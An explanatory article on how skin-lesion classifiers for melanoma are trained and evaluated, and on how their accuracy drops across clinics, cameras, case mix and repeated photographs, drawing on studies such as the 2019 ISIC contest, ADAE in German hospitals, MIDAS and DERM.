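# How skin-lesion classifiers lose accuracy across clinics, cameras and skin types, and what that means for melanoma screening

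## What does a skin-lesion classifier do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer program that takes a picture of a mark on the skin and returns a diagnosis or an estimate of how likely the mark is to be cancer. A neural network distinguished melanomas from moles in 1994, according to *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018). Some hospitals in England now use such programs to sort patients. The programs are often less accurate on pictures from a clinic, camera or group of patients not involved in their development.

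Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. It is far rarer than the other main skin cancers, but *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) attributes 75% of deaths from skin tumours to it. A surgeon can cure an early melanoma by cutting it out. Once the cancer has reached distant lymph nodes, five-year survival is about 35% (Kurtansky, *From Principles to Practice*).

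A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same pigment cells. Most adults have between 10 and 40, according to the National Cancer Institute. Its fact sheet *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma* explains that very few moles turn into melanoma and that most melanomas do not start as moles. Nevi are usually symmetrical in colour and structure, while melanomas are usually chaotic, but doctors confuse them because both have exceptions.

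Dermoscopy is the examination of the skin through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that suppresses surface reflection so that deeper structures are visible. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, put expert accuracy for melanoma at about 71% with the naked eye and 90% with a dermatoscope. Most classifiers work on dermoscopic images, which are pictures taken through a dermatoscope. A clinical photograph is an ordinary picture of the lesion.

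Researchers usually check a classifier's answers against histopathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope. Histopathology is a good reference standard, but it is less reliable for borderline lesions. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review, cites a study in which pathologists agreed only 50% of the time when distinguishing a severely abnormal nevus from a very thin melanoma. They agreed much more often on plainly benign or plainly malignant tissue. The review also describes a re-reading of old specimens at Massachusetts General Hospital, in which about a third of the abnormal growths that pathologists had called nevi twenty years earlier were diagnosed as melanomas.

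### From the lesion to a decision

DERM, a system that the London company Skin Analytics supplies to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), is used in a typical way. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS, describes the steps. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer then photographs it with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens and uploads the picture.

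DERM does not accept lesions that are hidden by hair or located on mucous membranes, palms, soles or nails. About 25% of urgent referrals are ineligible, according to the company's own figures. Those patients need a human assessor, and published accuracy figures exclude them.

For an eligible lesion, the software returns a label such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, atypical nevus or benign. If the image has features of several types, it assigns the most severe. Such labels are normally based on a score. In the 2019 contest that Combalia and colleagues analysed, for instance, entrants submitted a number between 0 and 1 to express confidence in each diagnosis. Someone then has to set an operating threshold, the score above which a lesion counts as suspicious. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If it labels the lesion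 cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do next.

How much an error matters depends on who reviews the software's output. Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial product for pigmented lesions, gives clinicians extra information when they are deciding whether to take a biopsy. The clinician can overrule it, so a wrong score does harm only when it changes the decision.

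In triage, the software sorts referrals before a specialist sees them. If a clinician then reviews every case (a "second read"), they can catch cancers that the software labelled benign. NICE's external assessors estimated that a review could raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to around 98%. But reviewing takes time, and at two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. DERM had missed at most 4% of the cancers there, so nearly all the overturned discharges must have been for lesions that were not cancer.

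Without a second read, a dermatologist still sees every false alarm but not a melanoma that the classifier labels benign. Only the patient or the family doctor can then get it re-examined. Two hospital sites have worked without a second read with 8,391 patients, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), a report from a European dermatology congress. The British Association of Dermatologists was more cautious in a 2025 statement quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, recommending that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there is more evidence.

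With a consumer app, the user takes the picture and reads the result outside a clinic, with nobody else there to notice a false reassurance. The picture is also likely to be worse. Tschandl and colleagues warn that their research images may differ from those lay people would take, because they had discarded blurred and poorly magnified ones. The distinction between apps and triage tools is also becoming less clear. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced a version of DERM that works from a standard smartphone, without a dermatoscope or a clinician's review, though patients would reach it through a healthcare provider. The performance claims in that announcement are the company's own.

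### How a network learns from labelled images

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on images already labelled with a diagnosis. Training adjusts the filters in the network's layers. İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, contrast these networks with older programs that measured features chosen by people, such as colour, texture and border.

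Hernández-Pérez and colleagues trained classifiers in a typical way, starting with six networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They showed each network skin images, measured how far its output was from the correct label, and adjusted its filters to reduce the error. Training ran for up to 130 passes through the images and stopped early if 20 passes brought no improvement. The team randomly flipped and cropped the images and varied their brightness and colour so that the networks wouldn't depend on one exact version of a picture. Because some diagnoses are rare, they drew training images so that every diagnosis appeared equally often. They set aside 20% of the images for testing.

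Most of the images for this kind of work come from a few public collections. The largest, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) Archive, has 549,575 public images in 53 datasets, according to Kurtansky. ISIC reports that it has also organised public contests since 2016. Many published accuracy figures come from these contests.

HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images, collected over 20 years at a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. It includes 6,705 images of nevi and 1,113 of melanomas, though İsmail Mendi and colleagues swap these two counts. Pathology confirmed about 53% of the diagnoses. For the others, Tschandl and colleagues relied on microscopic imaging of living skin, the agreement of two experts, or follow-up showing that a nevus had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. They used these methods only for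 benign lesions, so the melanoma labels are more reliable than many of the benign ones. They also excluded lesions without pigment and lesions under the nails or on mucous membranes, and corrected the colour of some images by hand.

BCN20000, from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, contains 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions from 2010 to 2016 (older texts give 19,424 images). It deliberately includes lesions on nails and mucous membranes, lesions with little pigment, and lesions too large for the dermatoscope's field of view. Histopathology confirmed every melanoma. A newer collection, *MILK10k* (2025), pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image of each lesion and covers 48 diagnoses. HAM10000 and BCN20000 still appear most often in research on accuracy across clinics.

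### The measures, on 100 lesions

Suppose a classifier scores 100 lesions, 10 of them melanomas and 90 benign. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity the classifier gives only four different scores.

| Score | Melanomas | Benign lesions | Share that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| All lesions | 10 | 90 | 10% |

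At an operating threshold of 0.40, the classifier flags every lesion that scores 0.40 or more. It flags 8 of the 10 melanomas, so its sensitivity, the share of melanomas that it flags, is 80%. It clears 73 of the 90 benign lesions, so its specificity, the share of benign lesions that it clears, is 81%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 raises sensitivity to 90% but reduces specificity to 54%, with no change to the network. A sensitivity figure is therefore of little use without its specificity, since a program that flags every lesion has a sensitivity of 100%.

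AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures accuracy without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 900 such pairs, and the melanoma scores higher in 760 of them after counting ties this way, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers like the measure because it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but a clinic uses only one, and two classifiers with equal AUROC can miss different numbers of melanomas at that threshold.

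Plain accuracy is misleading when most lesions have the same diagnosis. A program that called none of the 100 lesions melanoma would be right 90% of the time but find no melanomas. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class labeled correctly, averaged over the classes. By this measure, that program would score 50%, while the classifier in the table scores just under 81% at the 0.40 threshold. Guessing scores lower when there are more classes. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 46% with their best network, which chose among eight diagnoses, so guessing would score 12.5%.

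Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a classifier outputs and the observed frequencies. The classifier in the table is badly calibrated. Of the ten lesions with a score of 0.80, eight should be melanomas, but only five are. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.84, but a clinic that kept its threshold at 0.40 would flag only the top row and catch 5 melanomas instead of 8.

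### Screening and the assessment of suspicious lesions

Screening, strictly speaking, means examining people who have no symptoms, while assessment means examining a lesion that a patient or doctor already finds suspicious. Most classifier studies deal with assessment, although people use the word "screening" for both. For example, Skin Analytics (2026) promised "faster skin cancer screening" in an October press release about software that will sort referrals.

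The two differ first in how common cancer is. NICE reports that 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK turn out to be cancer. In a study of DERM+, another Skin Analytics product, the share was 52%, because the researchers recruited patients whose lesions doctors had already selected for biopsy. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports a sensitivity for melanoma of 93.7% and a specificity of 24.4%. The software missed about 8 of 126 melanomas and cleared about 117 of 479 lesions that were not malignant. The specificity was low partly because doctors do not biopsy obviously harmless moles, so the study did not include them. Melanomas that no doctor thought worth a biopsy were also left out, so the sensitivity figure does not show whether the software would have flagged them.

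When melanoma is rarer, a smaller share of flagged lesions are melanomas, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the table above, with the threshold at 0.40, 8 of the 25 flagged lesions are melanomas. If only one in every 1,000 lesions were a melanoma, a figure chosen only for illustration, the classifier would flag about 190 of every 1,000 lesions, and on average less than one of those would be a melanoma.

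### Distribution shift and external validation

Distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients used to develop a classifier and those it handles in use. *BenchMD* (2023), a benchmark for medical classifiers, compares three public image collections that differ in country, period and equipment: HAM10000, BCN20000 and a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs. The same label can also have different meanings, as the benchmark's "other diseases" class includes benign keratoses (harmless, often wart-like growths) in HAM10000 but not in BCN20000. Patients also differ within HAM10000. Those from Vienna were at high risk and often had many nevi, while those from Queensland typically had severe sun damage.

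External validation tests a classifier on images from a source that contributed nothing to its development. The 20% of images that Hernández-Pérez and colleagues held back do not qualify, because they come from the same hospital and cameras as the training images. Internal tests can also overstate accuracy when pictures of the same lesion appear in both the training and test sets. A careless split of BCN20000 can cause this, because the collection has more than three images per lesion. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* therefore used cleaned versions of both collections in most of its experiments. In 2022, Combalia and colleagues criticized the lack of external validation under realistic conditions, even for products already on sale. Some of their own test images came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied no training data, and the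 rest came from the two hospitals that had supplied it.

Skin colour is one of the differences such tests should cover, and researchers mostly record it with the Fitzpatrick scale. The scale runs from type I, skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, skin that never burns. Its main weakness is that it grades a reaction to sunlight but people use it as a label for colour. NICE's 2025 text equates types I to III with white skin and types V and VI with brown or black skin, which leaves type IV in neither group. Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures melanin more accurately. NICE revised the section containing that advice in March 2026, after feedback on clinical practice, but did not change its recommendations.

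## How much accuracy is lost when the images come from another clinic?

Skin-lesion classifiers have lost anywhere from a few hundredths of AUROC to more than 20 percentage points of balanced accuracy when tested on images from another clinic. The range is wide partly because researchers use different measures, and partly because clinics differ in their patients as well as their cameras.

A clinic's case mix is the mix of diagnoses, lesion stages and patients it sees. If nevi are more common and melanomas rarer at a new clinic, plain accuracy changes, but sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same as long as the nevi and melanomas look like those in the training images. If the new clinic's nevi are harder to classify or its melanomas subtler, those measures fall too, even with an identical camera. Most studies change the patients and the camera together, so the size of a fall isn't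 enough to identify its cause.

### Vienna and Barcelona in the 2019 contest

The largest comparison comes from the 2019 ISIC contest. Combalia and colleagues gave entrants 25,331 dermoscopic images covering eight diagnoses, taken from the Vienna collection HAM10000 and the Barcelona collection BCN20000. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions for 8,238 test images, using the images alone. The best algorithm reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. The other entries had a similar gap, averaging 22.3 percentage points.

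Mean AUROC fell far less than balanced accuracy, from 0.981 to 0.907. AUROC measures only how well an algorithm ranks lesions, and an algorithm that ranks them quite well can still lose balanced accuracy by mislabeling many of them.

Both hospitals had supplied training images, although no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. The algorithms did much worse on Barcelona's images even though they had already learned from its patients and cameras, so a change of clinic cannot fully explain the drop. Barcelona's collection also has harder lesions, including some with little pigment, and less strictly selected pictures.

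The 25 best algorithms correctly labelled 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment. For nevi, the share fell from 83% with pigment to 35% without.

Barcelona's test images also included diagnoses missing from the training set, but these account for only a minor part of the gap. The median balanced accuracy over all submissions was 68% for Vienna and 42% for Barcelona. Excluding the unfamiliar diagnoses raises Barcelona's figure to 49%, which narrows the gap from 26 points to 19. Much of that 7-point difference is arithmetic, since adding a ninth class that almost every algorithm gets wrong lowers an average over eight classes by about a ninth.

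Comparing dermatologists' accuracy on the two collections would help to show whether the algorithms did worse on Barcelona's images because the lesions were harder or because the algorithms generalised poorly. Combalia and colleagues asked 18 dermatologists to classify images from the test set. The dermatologists recognised 62% of the melanomas, compared with 58% for the average algorithm and 70% for the best three. But these figures combine images from all sources, so they do not show whether the dermatologists also found Barcelona's lesions harder.

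The contest suggests how much a tidy test set can overstate an algorithm's accuracy. The winner's balanced accuracy over the whole 2019 test set was 63.6%. The top score in the previous year's contest, which used HAM10000 as its benchmark, was 86.1%.

### ADAE in eight German hospitals

A stricter test is to try a finished algorithm at hospitals that had no part in its development. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) did this with ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), an open-source program that won the 2020 ISIC contest. ADAE combines 90 neural networks and classifies lesions only as melanoma or not melanoma. Its developers trained it only on public contest images, which covered 58,457 lesions, 5,106 of them melanomas.

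Between April 2021 and March 2023, doctors at eight German university hospitals photographed 1,910 lesions that they suspected were melanoma. They took six dermoscopic pictures of each lesion, varying the angle and position, then cut it out for pathologists to examine. The study excluded lesions near the eye or under a nail. The program, ADAE, combined its answers for the six pictures into one. Heinlein and colleagues used the lesions from hospital 8 to choose an operating threshold that gave a sensitivity of at least 85%, then tested ADAE on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals.

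ADAE flagged 602 of the 653 melanomas (92%), while the dermatologists who had examined the patients diagnosed 479 (73%). Its specificity was lower, as it cleared 618 of the 918 other lesions (67%) and the dermatologists cleared 760 (83%). Compared with the dermatologists, ADAE found 123 more melanomas and raised 142 more false alarms.

The dermatologists' 73% measures their diagnoses, not their decisions about which lesions to remove. They removed all the lesions, including the 174 melanomas they had diagnosed as something else. The figure also includes doctors who had not yet completed their specialist certification.

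With one picture per lesion, ADAE's AUROC was about 0.05 lower in the seven hospitals than on the contest's own test images. Heinlein and colleagues measured 0.951 on the contest images. In the hospitals, the AUROC was 0.916 with six pictures per lesion. With one picture it was 0.898, according to the preprint of the study, *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The one-picture figure is the fairer comparison because Heinlein and colleagues added the six-picture method themselves.

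Differences in the mix of lesions could account for much of this. Public collections contain many benign lesions that no doctor thought worth removing, and these are easy to tell from melanoma. In the German study, every benign lesion had looked suspicious to a doctor. ADAE's accuracy also varied widely between kinds of lesion within that study. Its AUROC was 0.917 for lesions wider than 6 millimetres and 0.802 for smaller ones. For the few lesions without pigment it was 0.673, and the program flagged only 37.5% of the melanomas among them.

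### The one hospital where ADAE did much worse

In six of the seven hospitals, the AUROC was between 0.890 and 0.937. At hospital 3 it was 0.775, compared with 0.921 for the other six combined. Sensitivity at hospital 3 was still 89.7%, so missed melanomas did not account for most of the loss.

Hospital 3 contributed 66 lesions, 39 of them melanomas. ADAE missed 4 of the melanomas; at its rate in the other six hospitals, it would have missed 3. It cleared only 9 of the 27 other lesions, but would have cleared about 18 at its rate elsewhere. The poor AUROC meant nine or ten extra false alarms and one extra missed melanoma.

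This outcome depended on the threshold. A higher one would have removed some of the false alarms but missed more melanomas.

The equipment is unlikely to have caused the drop, because hospital 3 used the same model of phone and dermatoscope as hospitals 1 and 2, though lighting and technique could have differed. Heinlein and colleagues point to the patients, who were older and had fairer skin on average. Age can explain only a little of the fall to 0.775. ADAE did worse in older people, but the median age at hospital 3 was only two and a half years higher than elsewhere (65.5 against 63), and even among patients over 74 the program's AUROC across all the test hospitals was 0.879.

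Nor does the high share of melanomas explain it. At hospital 3, 59% of the lesions were melanomas, but the share was 57% at hospital 4, where ADAE had its best AUROC. (The published table puts the melanoma counts for hospitals 2, 4 and 7 in the wrong rows. The counts in the preprint's supplement fit the reported sensitivities, and those for hospital 3 agree in both versions.)

The dermatologists correctly ruled out melanoma in only 16 of the 27 lesions that were not melanoma (59%), compared with 84% at the other hospitals. The lesions may have been difficult, or the dermatologists may simply have been more willing to diagnose melanoma, since they also recognised 36 of the 39 melanomas, a much higher share than elsewhere. Their balanced accuracy at this hospital was 76%, close to their 78% overall, while ADAE's was 62%, compared with 80% overall. If the lesions were unusually hard, they were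 hard mainly for the program, which had only pictures and a few patient details to work from.

Chance may also have played a part. With only 27 lesions to measure specificity on, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.660 to 0.877. One of the seven hospitals had to come last, and Heinlein and colleagues singled out Hospital 3 after seeing the results. Its difference from the other hospitals was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but would not be after correcting for seven possible comparisons of this kind. The result is a good reason to check each new site, but weak evidence about how often such sites occur.

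### Four models in American clinics

ADAE has also been tested twice in the United States. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, on patients who had agreed to a biopsy to exclude melanoma. The researchers chose in advance a threshold meant to give 95% sensitivity. The actual sensitivity was 96.8%, and the AUROC was 0.857.

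In a 2024 preprint, *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues ran ADAE and three other published models on a new image collection without adjusting any. The MIDAS images come from 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic, most of whom attended general skin clinics. The main analysis covers 1,046 biopsied lesions, of which only 9% were melanomas and about a fifth were basal cell carcinomas, a common and much less dangerous skin cancer.

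ADAE's AUROC fell to 0.82. Its sensitivity held at 96.9%, but it cleared only 13.1% of the lesions that were not melanoma. Chiou and colleagues suggest that case mix contributed. ADAE is meant to help with lesions that a clinician already suspects are melanoma, and MIDAS contains many other kinds. Flagging a basal cell carcinoma also counts as a false alarm on this measure, although the patient does have cancer.

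In the study's own figures, ADAE's specificity rose only to 17.0% when the test was restricted to moles, melanomas and related growths, so the other diagnoses explain only a small part of the low specificity. The remaining false alarms must have another cause, perhaps the pictures or the inclusion of moles unusual enough for a doctor to biopsy.

The other three models fared differently:

- HCI, a network trained on HAM10000, reads dermoscopic images. Its sensitivity for malignant lesions hardly changed, at 58.2% compared with 58.7% in the original study. Its specificity fell from 93.3% to 77.5%.
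- ModelDerm reads clinical photographs, and its training images came largely from South Korea. Its AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Sensitivity dropped from 62.7% to 46.8% and specificity from 90.0% to 79.0%, so no change of threshold could have restored both.
- DeepDerm reads both kinds of image. Its accuracy at sorting lesions into three broad groups fell from 72.1% to 43.3%, and it recognised only 28.0% of the malignant ones.

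DeepDerm's loss of accuracy is the most surprising, because some of its training images came from Stanford, and Stanford supplied 734 of the 796 patients in MIDAS. Chiou and colleagues found that it often misclassified growths in the outer skin as inflammation. Its earlier score came from a different set of lesions, so a change in the mix of cases could have lowered its accuracy even within the same institution.

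### Results from other image collections

For a Danish test published in 2022, researchers also trained networks on the 25,331 training images from the 2019 contest, then ran the networks on AISC-2021, a new set of 26,591 dermoscopic images. The networks were significantly less accurate there on nevi, melanomas and actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage). In a simulation of stand-alone melanoma diagnosis, they misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas.

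The 31.1% is the error rate on the new images, not the amount of accuracy lost. The best three entries in the 2019 contest had already missed about 30% of melanomas in the comparison with dermatologists. The Danish networks made these errors regardless of how deep the melanoma had grown, so a larger share of thin, early melanomas in the new collection is unlikely to explain them. In a simulated triage, the networks marked 92.7% of all lesions as suspicious, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 8.2%, so they would have spared specialists very little work.

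Candela Córcoles, De Ramón Fernández and colleagues (2026) made the newest of these comparisons in *MEL-IA*. They trained a network on images from BCN20000 and a second public set, together with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. In cross-validation, where each fifth of the images takes a turn as the test set, the network recognised 88% of melanomas. It recognised 60% on HAM10000, whose images come from other clinics.

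Overall accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, despite the loss of sensitivity to melanoma. This is because about two-thirds of the images in HAM10000 show nevi, and the network recognised nevi slightly better there than in cross-validation. But it misclassified 18% of the other lesions as nevi, up from 3% in cross-validation, while its specificity for melanoma rose from 95% to 98%. Some of the fall in sensitivity is therefore a change in the trade-off between missed melanomas and false alarms, and a lower threshold for melanoma would probably recover part of it.

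A mismatch between the two collections, in their images or their typical melanomas, is a more plausible explanation for this drop in accuracy than difficult lesions. HAM10000, the Vienna collection, was the easier of the two in the 2019 contest, so a network trained on Barcelona's images would do better on Vienna's if difficulty were the only factor.

However, the 88% may be too high. Candela Córcoles and colleagues split the images by diagnosis, which does not by itself keep BCN20000's repeated pictures of one lesion on the same side of the split. They also added altered copies of images to the rarer diagnoses, turning 540 images of actinic keratosis into 3,000. Sensitivity for that diagnosis then fell from 78% to 27% on HAM10000, a much larger drop than for melanoma. If near-copies ended up on both sides of the split, they inflated the accuracy measured on BCN20000, and the real loss on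 HAM10000 was smaller than it appears.

A 2025 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images*, links the loss of accuracy more directly to differences between patients. In it, four established network designs were trained on public images to separate malignant from non-malignant lesions, then tested on several private collections. The best network had an AUROC of 0.895 on data similar to its training data, and it performed fairly evenly across the private collections. Performance dropped markedly in groups whose ages and diagnoses differed strongly from those in the training data. This supports case mix as a cause, but it does not rule out differences in imaging, since a clinic with older patients may also use a different camera.

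### Which of the falls can be compared

In the table, "before" is the score on familiar images or in an earlier study, and "after" is the score on the new images. All the models use dermoscopic images except ModelDerm, which uses clinical photographs, and DeepDerm, which uses both.

| Study and model | Training source | Test source (before → after) | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
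| Combalia and colleagues, best entry | Vienna and Barcelona | Vienna → Barcelona | Balanced accuracy | 82.0% | 58.8% |
| Combalia and colleagues | Vienna and Barcelona | Vienna → Barcelona | Mean AUROC | 0.981 | 0.907 |
| Heinlein and colleagues, ADAE | Public contest images | Contest test set → seven German hospitals | AUROC, melanoma | 0.951 | 0.898 (one picture), 0.916 (six) |
| Heinlein and colleagues, ADAE | Public contest images | Six German hospitals → hospital 3 | AUROC, melanoma | 0.921 | 0.775 |
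| Chiou and colleagues, ADAE | Public contest images | New York → MIDAS | AUROC, melanoma | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| Chiou and colleagues, HCI | HAM10000 | Original study → MIDAS | Specificity, malignancy | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Chiou and colleagues, ModelDerm | Largely South Korea | Original study → MIDAS | AUROC, malignancy | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Chiou and colleagues, DeepDerm | Public collections and Stanford | Original study → MIDAS | Accuracy, three groups | 72.1% | 43.3% |
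| Danish test | 2019 contest images | AISC-2021 | Melanomas recognised | – | 68.9% |
| Candela Córcoles and colleagues | BCN20000 and a second public set | Cross-validation → HAM10000 | Sensitivity, melanoma | 88% | 60% |
| *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* | Public collections | Familiar data → private collections | AUROC, malignancy | 0.895 | Marked drops in some groups |

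The ADAE figures are the easiest to compare, because the program, the question and the measure stay the same. ADAE's AUROC was 0.951 in the contest, about 0.90 in Germany with one picture per lesion, 0.857 in New York and 0.82 in MIDAS. Case mix explains the first drop better than the later ones, since all three clinical studies tested lesions that doctors had chosen to remove or biopsy. That shared selection does not explain the differences among the three studies. Their patients and proportions of other diagnoses differed, and their doctors may have had different standards for deciding what to biopsy.

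ADAE's specificity was much lower in MIDAS (13.1%) than in Germany (67%), partly because the two studies had different sensitivity targets. Heinlein and colleagues aimed for at least 85%, while Chiou and colleagues kept the stricter target of 95%, and a higher target means more false alarms on any set of images. ADAE also separated the lesions less well in MIDAS, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.898 in Germany, but by much less than you would infer from the specificities alone.

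The remaining rows measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Combalia and colleagues' fall of 23 points is an average over many diagnoses, while the MEL-IA network's fall of 28 points is for melanoma alone. The 23-point fall also occurred at a hospital that had supplied training images, so it reflects hard cases and poor pictures more than an unfamiliar clinic. The MEL-IA result is closer to a true test of a change of source, though its starting figure is doubtful.

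None of these studies included photographs of the same lesions taken with two clinics' equipment, so their results can't separate the effect of imaging from that of the patients.

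## How much do the camera and the way the picture is taken matter?

Switching phones seems to change a classifier's overall accuracy only slightly, but it often changes the answer for an individual lesion. Badly taken pictures appear to do more harm than an unfamiliar phone. Both conclusions are tentative, because few researchers have photographed the same lesions with several devices.

### What differs from one device to another

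To interpret a dermoscopic image, doctors look at its colours and at structures such as globules, streaks and net-like patterns. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* therefore calls accurate colour and high resolution critical. Devices differ in both, and in several other ways.

| Difference | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Polarised or non-polarised light | Polarising filters block glare from the skin's surface, so blood vessels and other deeper structures stand out. Non-polarised light shows surface features better, such as the small white cysts in some harmless growths. |
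| Contact or non-contact | A glass plate pressed against the skin flattens the lesion and can squeeze blood out of small vessels, so red areas look paler. Without contact the vessels stay visible, but distance and focus vary more. |
| Magnification | Higher magnification spreads each structure over more pixels, but a large lesion may no longer fit in the frame. |
| Vignetting | The lens darkens the picture towards its edges. A phone attached to a dermatoscope often records a round image with a black margin. |
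| White balance | The camera corrects for the colour of the light. A different correction can make the same brown mole look redder or bluer. |
| Sharpening and compression | Phone software exaggerates edges and discards fine detail to save space, which can alter the thin pigment lines that doctors look for. |

Some imaging conditions vary even with a single device. Many dermatoscopes can switch between polarised and non-polarised light, and the doctors in the German study of ADAE deliberately used both when they took six pictures of each lesion.

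Later processing adds further differences. One of the Vienna systems used for HAM10000 recorded non-square pixels. Tschandl and colleagues cropped its images to 800 by 600 pixels, centred the lesions where necessary and corrected the proportions. Heinlein and colleagues cropped away most of the black margin and resized each picture before ADAE analysed it. If a clinic skips a step like these, the network receives a differently framed or stretched picture, even from the same camera.

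### The same lesions on three phones

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) came closest to isolating the effect of the camera. The researchers photographed suspicious lesions at four NHS trusts with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, each fitted with the same model of dermoscopic lens. DERM, which is made by Skin Analytics, then analysed the pictures. Skin Analytics employed some of the researchers.

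AUROC differed little between the phones. On biopsied lesions, the AUROC for squamous cell carcinoma, another common skin cancer, was 0.85 with the Samsung and about 0.89 with either iPhone. For basal cell carcinoma, it was 0.87 with the Samsung and about 0.90 with either iPhone. For melanoma, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, but the study included only 16 melanomas, too few to rank the phones.

DERM's labels for individual lesions were much less stable. It gave the same label to both iPhone pictures of a lesion in 73% of cases, but to a Samsung picture and an iPhone picture in only 60% to 62%. Many of these changes would not affect a patient's care, because a dermatologist reviews the case whichever type of cancer the label is for.

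Some changes were more serious. DERM labelled 19 of 22 atypical nevi (86%) as atypical or something worse from the iPhone 6S pictures, compared with 8 of 21 (38%) from the Samsung pictures. This is a large gap, although it is based on few nevi.

The thresholds, which Marsden and colleagues had fixed in advance, also worked differently on each phone. DERM wrongly flagged 26% to 35% of non-melanoma lesions as suspected melanoma, with the highest rate on the Samsung. It identified every melanoma photographed with two of the phones but missed one of 15 with the third, so the abstract's statement that it classified all 16 correctly does not hold for every phone. These differences are a good reason for a manufacturer to restrict its product to one phone and lens.

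Part of the disagreement may come from small changes in angle, focus or pressure between shots. Marsden and colleagues compared phones with each other, but not repeated pictures from one phone, so their results don't show how much these changes matter. Labels matched 11 to 13 percentage points less often when one of the phones was the Samsung, which suggests that the camera itself had an effect. If changes between shots were the only cause, labels should match about equally often for every pair of phones.

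The study used the same lens throughout, so it does not cover differences between dermatoscopes. HAM10000 contains some images for comparing dermatoscopes. Doctors in Vienna photographed some melanomas with two dermoscopic systems, and Tschandl and colleagues gave the pictures of each lesion a common identifier.

A much larger matched collection shows facial skin instead of lesions. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025) uses ordinary photographs of 965 people, taken with a single-lens reflex camera, a tablet and a smartphone. Researchers can use the collection to compare skin measurements between types of device, but not to compare melanoma diagnosis. It doesn't include the makes or models of the devices either.

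### A second photograph of the same lesion

A classifier's answer can change even within one clinic. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to distinguish melanomas from nevi and confirmed that the networks performed about as well as dermatologists. They then tested the networks on less tidy pictures, including consecutive cases referred for remote assessment at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. For such referrals, clinics usually photograph a lesion at several angles and magnifications, with and without a dermatoscope.

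In that collection, 79 lesions had more than one picture. For 24 of them (30%), the main network classified one picture as melanoma and another as nevus. Some of the conflicting pictures looked very similar. The operating threshold was a melanoma probability of 20.9%, which Young and colleagues chose to match dermatologists' sensitivity.

Young and colleagues also altered single pictures by computer. Rotating or mirroring a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, changed the classification of 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. In the San Francisco referrals, 16 of 101 changed. This surprised them because they had already used the same kinds of alteration in training.

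The median change in the melanoma probability was only 1.4 percentage points, but that is enough to change the result when a lesion's score is close to the threshold. For example, a nevus that scores 20% in one picture and 22% in another goes from cleared to flagged.

These percentages overstate the loss of accuracy, because when two answers conflict, the wrong one is sometimes the answer for the original picture. The percentages also depend on how many alterations the researchers try, since one changed answer is enough to count a lesion as inconsistent. Still, for a patient whose lesion scores near the threshold, the result may depend on which picture the nurse uploads.

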